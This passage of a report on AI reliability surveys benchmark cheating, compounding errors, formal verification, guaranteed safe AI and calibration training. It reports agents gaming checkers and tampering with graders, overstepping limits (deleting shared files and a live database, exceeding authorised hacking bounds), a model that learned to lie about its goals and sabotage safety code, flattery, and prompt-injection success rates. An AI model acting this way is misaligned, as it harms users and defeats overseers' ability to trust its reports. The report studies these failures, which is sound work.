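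Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are hard for machines, so these figures do not estimate how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions. An original question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The best models would presumably score higher on a random sample of easy questions. The gap between the second and third rows is more informative, since both come from the same questions.

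Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning before answering helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to finish a task while breaking the rules or defeating the task's purpose. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often this happens. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each scenario variant. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

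The table shows the average share of runs in which some of the models cheated. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
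| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that results for another model, Beam, varied widely by scenario on Gray Swan's benchmark. In a hacking exercise, Beam stayed within the authorised limits in all five runs when it could succeed that way, but went outside them in four of five runs when it could not. In three of five runs where nothing else would unblock the task, it also overwrote a software registry that other people used. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that an agent's good behaviour on tasks with an honest solution is weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks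 without one.

Results from different tests of cheating are hard to compare. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined 1,300 attempts at very long software tasks and found that in 10.2% of them the agent submitted work containing a clear way around the checker. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. *OWE-Bench* (2026), also on long engineering tasks, found any attempt to cheat in only 1.3% of 2,912 trials. The two tests used different models, tasks and definitions. In both, tampering with the grader earned no credit, so good defences can protect a score even when the agent is untrustworthy.

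A system can also be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempted cheating in OWE-Bench, at 5.3%, but Fakti.bg lists it among the models that best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Users report similar behavior outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating. It rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about tasks that went well, so the collection cannot show how often agents fail.

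### Errors over a long task

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps, it would have to get each one right 99.99% of the time.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a related gap in terms of task length, defined as the time a skilled person would need for the task. It estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% length would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% length. A model with a 50% chance of success on ten-hour tasks would then have an 80% chance on 3.2-hour tasks and a 99% chance only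 on tasks of about nine minutes. The 80% length would be an even smaller share of the 50% length if the model also failed at certain kinds of task regardless of their length.

Real errors are not independent, partly because one cause can affect many steps. An agent may get every step wrong when it misunderstands its instructions but nearly every step right otherwise. In an extreme case, an agent fails at every step of one task in 100 and makes no errors in the other 99. It is right at 99% of steps, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%.

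Shared causes of failure also weaken the usual remedy of adding a second agent to check the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% get past when the checkers are copies of one model and miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so they warn against multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities.

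The simple calculation is also misleading because an error need not ruin the task. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. The table shows how much this helps if the agent still makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs some of its errors before they do harm.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
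| 99% | 99% |

Agents are good at recovering when the problem is obvious. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, most models did almost as well with deliberately introduced tool faults as without them, since an agent can retry a failed request or find another way to do the task. But rewording the instructions, which should be harmless, lowered many models' scores. An agent that misreads its instructions gets no warning like the error message a failed tool usually returns.

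Checking one's own work also fails if the check repeats the original mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. In one, a model rotated a crooked photograph to straighten it, looked at the result, judged it level and submitted it, though it was still tilted by 3 degrees. Perception errors caused 48 of the 63 failures on tasks where the model could see the effect of its actions and adjust.

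Some actions cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Even an agent that noticed such a mistake at once might be unable to reverse it, so recovery depends on backups and permissions as well as on the model.

### Where the remaining failures come from

Some of the failures occur because models lack an ability. Such failures should persist over repeated attempts and be common to models from different companies. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found this pattern in counting. Even when a problem was marked as solved if any of three attempts was correct, models solved an average of only 16.0% of the counting problems, and the best model solved 27.5%. Models that did better overall still counted poorly. Using existing skills more consistently would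 not improve their counting much.

The errors in Humanity's First Exam are different. The best models could answer at least one question in every family, so they had some of the required ability but did not always apply it. Outcome RL often reduces this kind of failure in mathematics. It may help less in vision if the model misperceives the picture from the start, which would explain why extra reasoning helped so little.

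Cheating is more likely to come from reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes, a risk that NIST, the US standards agency, describes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers one of the few comparisons between related models. DeepSeek-V3 took dishonest shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model, did so in 13.9%. But V3 also had ordinary assistant training, so the difference could come from R1-Zero's lack of that training as well as from its reinforcement learning.

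An experiment at Anthropic gives stronger evidence that bad rewards can have this effect. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to lie about its goals and sabotage code for safety research. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

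Pretraining seems to have mattered in that experiment too. The reward taught the model to cheat, but habits from pretraining may have determined how much other misbehaviour came with it. When the training instructions allowed cheating, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other ways. When they strictly forbade it, the other misbehaviour got worse. This fits the persona selection model, since taking a permitted shortcut isn't a sign of bad character.

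Ability and rewards can also combine to cause a single failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat, such as a readable copy of the solution, in programming tasks for five agents. The agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks, and instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. A more capable model might therefore cheat less only because it needs to less often, and it would cheat again on tasks beyond its ability, much as Beam did in the hacking exercise.

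There is less evidence that pretraining habits directly cause everyday errors in released systems. One category in Humanity's First Exam tests whether models can follow instructions that go against their natural way of answering, and a failure there looks like a pretraining habit overriding the instruction. But post-training also creates habits, such as the tuned models' tendency to answer 50% to puzzles about coins, so a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which stage caused it.

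### Why tests of finished models cannot settle the cause

Tests of released systems show that AI systems can remain seriously unreliable after extensive training, but they cannot show how reliable the same systems would be with less training. Testers would need the base models for that comparison, and leading companies do not normally release them or describe their training in enough detail for anyone to reconstruct those models.

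Improvement over time is hard to attribute to any one cause, because a newer model may differ from its predecessor in size, pretraining text, rewards and the software around it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained recent models for calibration and safety, since those measures improved more than consistency did, but they cannot confirm this because the training is secret. Consistency may have lagged because developers neglected it or because it is harder to train, and these explanations lead to different advice.

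The same difficulty applies to Google's models, whose cheating rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google may have achieved the lowest rate by closing loopholes in its training tasks, penalising cheating directly or building a model that could solve more of the scenarios honestly.

Fully documented models such as Olmo 3 allow a better test. Researchers could ask the model the same easy questions many times after each stage of training and see when its answers became consistent. Cheating would be harder to trace this way, because researchers can't measure how honestly an agent does a task until it is able to attempt it.

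## Systems proved correct against a specification

Software that is correct by construction is attractive because a proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the cases testers run. The method requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It involves no training, although heavily trained models now write many of the proofs.

### Deriving a program from its specification

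From the late 1960s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, working backwards from the specification, rather than write the program first and look for errors afterwards. For each instruction, the programmer works out what must be true before it runs for the required result to hold afterwards. Dijkstra called this condition the weakest precondition.

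Suppose a program must set z to the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification is

z ≥ x, and z ≥ y, and (z = x or z = y)

One candidate instruction is "set z to x". Putting x in place of z gives x ≥ x, and x ≥ y, and (x = x or x = y). Only the middle condition can fail, so this instruction is right exactly when x ≥ y. By the same reasoning, "set z to y" is right exactly when y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions always holds, so these steps both produce the program "if x ≥ y, set z to x; otherwise, set z to y" and prove it correct.

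The best-known proof about a larger program concerns seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. Its developers wrote it in the programming language C and proved that it does only what an abstract specification allows, rather than calculating each line as Dijkstra would have done. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of C.

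Few projects had the resources for that, and some computer scientists doubted that it was worthwhile at all. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and build on it, and that nobody would do this for a long, dull proof about a program. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes engineers' renewed interest in formal verification mainly to AI. Coding agents write programs that people don't fully understand, and they also make proofs faster to produce.

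Proof-checking software answers much of the 1979 objection, because people no longer have to read the proof. They still have to read the specification, which is easy to write badly.

### What a specification can leave out

A sorting program can lose entries and still be proved correct if its specification requires only that the output be in order. Even a program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, because an empty list has no items out of order.

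The repair is to require the same items as well. If a is the input list and b the output, the two conditions are:

- b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ
- for every value v, b contains v exactly as many times as a does

The table applies them to the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In order | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No, because one 3 is missing |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

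The specification has to count how many times each value appears, because a condition that only checked which values appear would accept "1, 3". For lists of numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input. They don't limit running time, so a program that takes a century to sort ten numbers could pass.

"Be helpful and honest" can't be turned into a formal specification in the same way. For example, an assistant that never replies would satisfy a specification requiring every statement it makes to be true, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. Such a specification would also need a formula that separates true statements from false ones on every subject. Requiring the assistant to say only what it believes would remove the need for that formula, but someone would then have to define precisely what counts as a belief in a neural network.

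To rule out silence, the specification would also need a condition that the assistant helps the user. In the sorting example, the extra condition was a count that a machine can carry out. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for helpfulness, which depends on what the user wanted, and users often express that badly or haven't decided. A developer could substitute something measurable, such as users' ratings, but the specification would then precisely define something other than helpfulness. For example, users who tried one GPT-4o update before its release responded well to it, even though it flattered people.

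Engineers call the two problems verification and validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof can complete the verification of a program, but it can't show that the specification meets people's needs. Validation takes a few minutes' thought for a sorting program but is most of the work for a general assistant.

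### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much less effort proofs now required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code (Keles, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

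The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Each fuzz test contains a rough specification, which is that the program should finish normally on any input. Testing can't cover every case, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

Claude and the researchers replaced the sampling with a proof:

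1. They compiled a test and its library into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. They stated as a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers had written into the code).
3. Claude wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, accepted or rejected it.
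4. Where a bug made the theorem false, Claude patched the code and proved the property for the patched version.

They did this for 239 test entry points. One of the bugs they found, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary fuzzing had missed some of these bugs for years.

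The theorems cover single-threaded programs with all their library code in one file, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux. Anyone who relies on the theorems has to trust that the model matches real processors and the real Linux, that each theorem states the property its fuzz test was meant to check, and that Rocq's kernel is sound. Most people run these libraries on other processors, using differently compiled copies that the proofs don't directly cover. Anthropic itself says verified software is not free of bugs.

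The property is also modest. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could satisfy the theorem unless an assertion caught the problem. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is uneven because seL4's specification describes what the kernel has to do, while Claude's theorems mostly describe what the libraries must not do.

A Google DeepMind project on the messaging app Signal came closer to a full specification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how people and Gemini 4 Carbon agents first wrote a specification of the app's encryption library. The agents then wrote about 1.2 million lines about the reasoning behind the protocol in Lean, a proof language. Another 5.3 million lines connect the compiled program's instructions to a formal model of the processor and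 operating system. The agents marked 1% of the codebase for people to review. Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe, because the proof covers only the encryption library, not the rest of the app or the phone.

Both teams worked on compiled code, which reduces what users have to trust. A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, introduces an error. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for proving properties of the compiled file. The announced proof covers a complete Linux process on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. An older solution is to prove the compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, did. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert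 among the first major successes of large-scale software verification.

Bugs in verified software tend to be in the parts the proof leaves out. *Who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs covering compression and decompression. The module that reads an archive's headers had no proofs, and it reserved however much memory an untrusted file specified. A second bug was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting software that every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct. The article also describes 2011 tests of CompCert, in which researchers found bugs in its unproved front end and none in its proved optimisation stages. This is good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the code they cover.

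### An unreliable author and a reliable checker

Claude makes mistakes, sometimes breaks rules and may give different answers to the same question. Its proofs are still dependable once a proof checker accepts them, because the checker verifies them independently of Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

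A high pass@k is enough in this arrangement. If a model writes a valid proof in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 attempts, and the checker identifies it.

The checker has to be extremely reliable, though, especially for harder problems. Suppose it wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If 1% of the model's attempts are valid, about 9% of the accepted proofs are invalid. If only one attempt in 10,000 is valid, about 91% of the accepted proofs are invalid. Reinforcement learning could make this worse by rewarding the model for exploiting any flaw it finds in the checker.

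Such flaws do occur. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about sequences of whole numbers. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to have the same bug.

In November 2026, mathematicians relied on formally verified software to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who produced it with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Both checkers have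 been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result exceedingly likely to be correct, but added that no human understands it yet.

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem means what its author intended. In mathematics, people can often check this because the statement is short even when the proof is very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof. The statement of the theorem takes one line, and a program confirmed that this line matched the version in Lean's standard mathematics library.

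A research paper can be wrong even when its formal proof passes. The proof checker Lean would reject a formal argument with a sign error, but it doesn't compare the formal statement with the prose, so a mistake in either can go undetected. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts, and Mehta warns in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that even the computer checks meant to confirm those results can go wrong.

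### When AI also writes the specification

Software specifications can be much longer than the statement of Fermat's theorem, so developers are tempted to have AI write those too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 restate a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

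Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but argue that the exercise did not show that the software was correct, because each proof concerned the AI's own model of the code and its account of what the code should do. As proofs get easier to produce, they say, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. About a tenth of the machine-written specifications accepted in the AUXSPEC experiment were wrong, which gives an idea of the risk.

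An AI-written model can also be accurate but of little use. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that some ways of describing a program make it very hard to prove anything about it. For example, a sorting procedure may be easy to prove correct if it works through a list from one end, but difficult if it starts from the other.

In another experiment, Anthropic measured how much it helps an AI find bugs to be given the rules that the software should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the test, which used 21 known logic bugs that each broke such a rule. Claude Mythos 5 either had to work out the rule from the source code alone or received it from the researchers. When Claude wrote informal correctness proofs, it found 8 of the bugs without the rules and all 21 with them. An agent that reviewed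 the code found 11 without the rules and 20 with them.

The researchers gave the model the rule that each bug broke, so they also told it roughly where to look. A developer who doesn't know of any bugs has to write down every rule that matters, and would probably see a smaller improvement. Still, the model found every bug once it had the rule, which suggests that missing specifications limited it more than weak reasoning did.

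### Proving properties of a trained network

In all of these projects, the proofs are about programs or theorems, and the language model that wrote them remains unverified. Researchers can also prove properties of a trained network directly, because a network is a fixed sequence of calculations.

A tiny network illustrates how such a proof works and why it gets difficult. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1. One such unit receives x and outputs h₁, another receives x − 0.5 and outputs h₂, and the network outputs y = h₁ − h₂. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

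A quick method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Since h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5, y must be between −0.5 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't take into account that both units depend on the same x.

An exact method considers each state of the second unit. When x is at most 0.5, the unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. When x is larger, the unit outputs x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The claim therefore holds in both cases. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require checking 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

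In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues found a way to avoid examining most of these cases. They applied it to networks, each with 300 such units, from a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property they checked was that a network never outputs "clear" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They proved some properties for many of the networks and found inputs that violated others.

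Later tools can handle larger networks, and researchers often use them to prove that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change the label a network gives it. Such a proof is useful against some attacks, but it doesn't show that the label is right. For the aircraft networks, engineers could write the property in terms of distances, speeds and angles. Large language models have far more units, and their inputs are sentences. Nobody can write down all the sentences that count as, say, a request for help with a crime. Faster verifiers would help with the size of the models, but there would still be no written property for them to check.

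Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply, but not that the reply is true. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The tool would let a customer detect a provider that had secretly switched to a cheaper model.

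### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a research strategy called guaranteed safe AI, which would extend proof from what a program computes to what an AI system does in the world. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
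- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is accurate.

The guarantee can be a limit on risk, such as

P(the system violates S, according to W) ≤ ε

where S is the specification, W the world model and ε a small probability.

Suppose an AI system drives a train, and the specification is that the train never passes a red signal. In the world model, the brakes slow the train by at least a = 0.8 metres per second every second, so a train travelling at speed v stops within v²/(2a). At 40 metres per second that is 1,000 metres, so the verifier has to show that the system always starts braking at least 1,000 metres before a red signal. Even if the proof contains no mistake, the train can still pass a red signal if the world model is wrong. If wet leaves on the track reduce a to 0.5, the train needs 1,600 metres to stop,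 and if it starts braking 1,000 metres before the signal, it passes the signal by 600 metres.

Objections to the strategy usually concern the world model or the specification. A train has few parts that matter, and engineers can measure them. For an assistant that advises people about their health or finances, the world model would have to predict how people respond to what they read. The specification would have to define harm to include bad advice, lost opportunities and consequences that appear years later.

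Supporters have reasonable replies for narrow tasks. A world model can be cautious instead of exact. If it allows for any braking rate between 0.5 and 1.2, the proof also covers wet leaves, though the train will usually brake earlier than necessary. The system can also compare sensor readings with the model and stop the train when the two disagree. And a specification doesn't have to define everything good if it rules out the particular disasters people worry about.

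These replies work less well for a general assistant. A world model cautious enough to include every way people might react to a sentence would probably leave the assistant with nothing it could say, which is the empty list again. "No disasters" is also hard to define. A rule against releasing a dangerous virus, for example, needs a way to distinguish dangerous laboratory instructions from harmless ones, even for viruses that nobody has studied.

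The people behind the proposal thought in 2024 that enough effort could plausibly put it into practice fairly soon. Dalrymple set up a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency, to develop the necessary tools. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Barrett, who co-wrote the proposal with Dalrymple, is now co-chief executive of &Truth, a start-up that aims to have AI verify ordinary software.

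Since then, verification has advanced much faster than the other two parts. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries also used world models, but those models described processors and operating systems, which people design to follow exact rules. Even there, Metz notes, someone has to write the specification first, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. None of these projects tried to prove anything about an AI system's effects on people.

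### Guarding a learned part with simpler ones

Engineers in another tradition accept that learned parts will fail. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three strategies from safety engineering. Engineers can keep faults out of a system, detect and correct errors before they cause a failure, or limit the damage of a failure and recover from it.

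Safety-critical computer systems, such as those that control aircraft, rely mainly on keeping faults out, and typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish such a rate, because reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 billion independent tests without a single failure. Engineers close the gap by understanding in detail how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and can't follow its internal workings. In a 2025 revision, they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. AI had not yet written proofs on the scale it reached in 2026. That progress weakens the criticism of the verifier but doesn't resolve the doubts about the other two parts.

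Their alternative is to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can fully check. In the train example, a neural network could choose the speed to save energy, while a separate program measured the speed and the distance to the next red signal and applied the brakes whenever that distance fell to v²/(2a). Engineers could prove this short program correct without knowing anything about the network. The train would stop in time however badly the network behaved, provided that the brakes worked and the measurements and the value of a were correct.

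The train's guard is simple because instruments can measure speed and distance. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to depend less on that network, such as combining different kinds of perception and restricting the car to narrowly defined conditions. They also suggest layers of guards, with conventionally engineered ones at the bottom. These measures reduce the risk, but the car's guard is still less certain than the train's, because two perception systems may both fail in the same fog.

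Systems can also fail even when every component meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many serious accidents to unforeseen interactions between parts that were working correctly, such as the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes linked to its automatic control system. AI adds to this risk because a system that uses ordinary language becomes involved in people's work in ways its designers may not expect.

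Guards need a definite safety requirement to recognise an error. For general-purpose models, where such requirements are scarce, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on recovering from failures. They warn that this approach is unsuitable where a failure would be irreversible or catastrophic.

A guard can control some actions of even a general-purpose agent. "Give good advice" has no specification, but "delete no live database without a named person's approval" can have one, and a small program that controls access to the database could enforce it. Such a guard would have stopped Replit's assistant from deleting the company's data, however the model had been trained, but it would not stop an agent from persuading the named person to approve the deletion.

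## Proposals for more reliable machine reasoning

A guard can stop a bad action, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. Several research groups want to improve the reasoning itself so that there are fewer errors to catch. Their proposals range from adding a term to the training reward to replacing language models entirely. The more ambitious proposals have little experimental evidence.

### Being right on every input

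Developers usually train and test a model on its average error over some collection of examples. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that this cannot produce reliable deduction, where one wrong step ruins the conclusion. They propose a stricter goal called exact learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988 and which judges a learner by its worst input:

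average loss = mean of ℓ(x) over the inputs x

exact-learning loss = maximum of ℓ(x) over the inputs x

Here ℓ(x) is 1 if the answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. A system that errs once in a million inputs has a very low average loss but the highest possible exact-learning loss.

For example, suppose a system has to learn whether the first of two 20-digit binary numbers is at least as large as the second. If it mistakenly learned to check whether the first is strictly larger, it would be wrong whenever the numbers were equal. Only about one random pair in a million is equal, so it would still be right on about 99.9999% of random pairs.

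György and colleagues prove that no learner can reliably tell two such rules apart with fewer than about 524,000 random examples. With fewer, there is at least a 50% chance that no equal pair appears. If none does, every example fits both rules and the learner has to guess. As a result, it fails at least a quarter of the time for at least one of the rules. For 50-digit numbers, the threshold rises to about 560 trillion examples.

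Choosing examples carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. One simple kind of learner, which draws its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, needs at most 82 well-chosen examples to learn the 20-digit rule exactly. The same 82 would probably not be enough for a neural network, and more powerful learners generally need larger sets.

Teaching a model the individual steps of a deduction also helps. The team trained a small language model on logic puzzles, which give some facts and if-then rules and ask whether another fact follows. In earlier work, a network trained on puzzles generated in one way had failed on puzzles generated in another. When the training examples spelled out each deduction, the team's model scored 100% on puzzles like those in its training and 99.9% on puzzles generated differently, which is a large improvement but still not perfect.

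A system that is correct from the start may not stay correct if it keeps learning. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck (2023) that started with a network whose parameters already solved a logic problem exactly. Training the network to predict the next token on examples of the same problem could destroy the exact solution.

The most obvious objection is that existing methods are working, and developers may reach the same goal by fixing one weakness after another. The case for this view has grown stronger since 2025, as newer models no longer make many of the simple mistakes György and colleagues list and have helped prove major theorems. But even the best models in Humanity's First Exam sometimes got easy questions wrong, which fits György and colleagues' observation that people keep finding new mistakes of the same kind.

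It is also hard to know whether a learner has succeeded, since even 20-digit binary numbers form about a trillion pairs to check. A developer could avoid this problem by having a model translate each question into a formal language and an ordinary program do the deduction, but then the translation has to be perfect. One cited system correctly translated 76% of problems like those in its training and 46% of others.

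Exact learning would still require training, but with a different goal and a different choice of examples. Nobody has yet achieved it for a general language model. It also applies only to questions with a definite set of right answers, which excludes much of what people ask an assistant.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

People make errors in reasoning too, but they often catch them by double-checking a surprising result, noticing that they are repeating the same steps, or deciding that a question deserves more time. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Language models may have learned less of it than of other skills because people rarely write it down. The web has many finished arguments but few records of how their writers found the mistakes in earlier versions.

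*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time planning and assessing their own thinking, while the models often rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompts that recommended a suitable type of thinking helped on some problems but made performance worse almost as often. This is limited evidence about current systems because the models are now at least a year old and spoken commentary may not be comparable with a model's reasoning text.

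Some models seem to have useful information about their own errors that they don't act on. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can often predict whether its answer is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) found models that expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a confident final answer.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe three tasks for metacognition: getting the information a strategy needs, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result is plausible. Their examples include a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. They suggest rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right. They also suggest adding checkpoints where a model must stop and reconsider if its confidence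 is low, or a separate module that criticises its reasoning. The paper is an opinion article and doesn't test any of these ideas.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that in people these abilities are mainly products of evolution, built into the structure of the brain. If so, training alone may never give them to current models, just as exposure to language would not teach a squirrel to talk. They doubt that training is enough partly because a language model produces one token at a time without explicitly planning ahead. This argument is less convincing for models that reason at length, since everything they write becomes part of their input and they can go back over earlier steps.

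A more practical objection is that better self-checking doesn't remove the reward for pleasing people. A model may find the flaw in a user's business plan and still not mention it if users rate agreement more highly. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows how strong that pressure can be. The incentives are better in programming, because customers want working code and tests expose errors. Better self-checking would therefore probably improve technical work sooner than conversation.

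### Training models to state their confidence

One part of self-monitoring is easy to measure, which is whether a model knows how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this directly with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and then states its confidence. Its reward is

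R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1.

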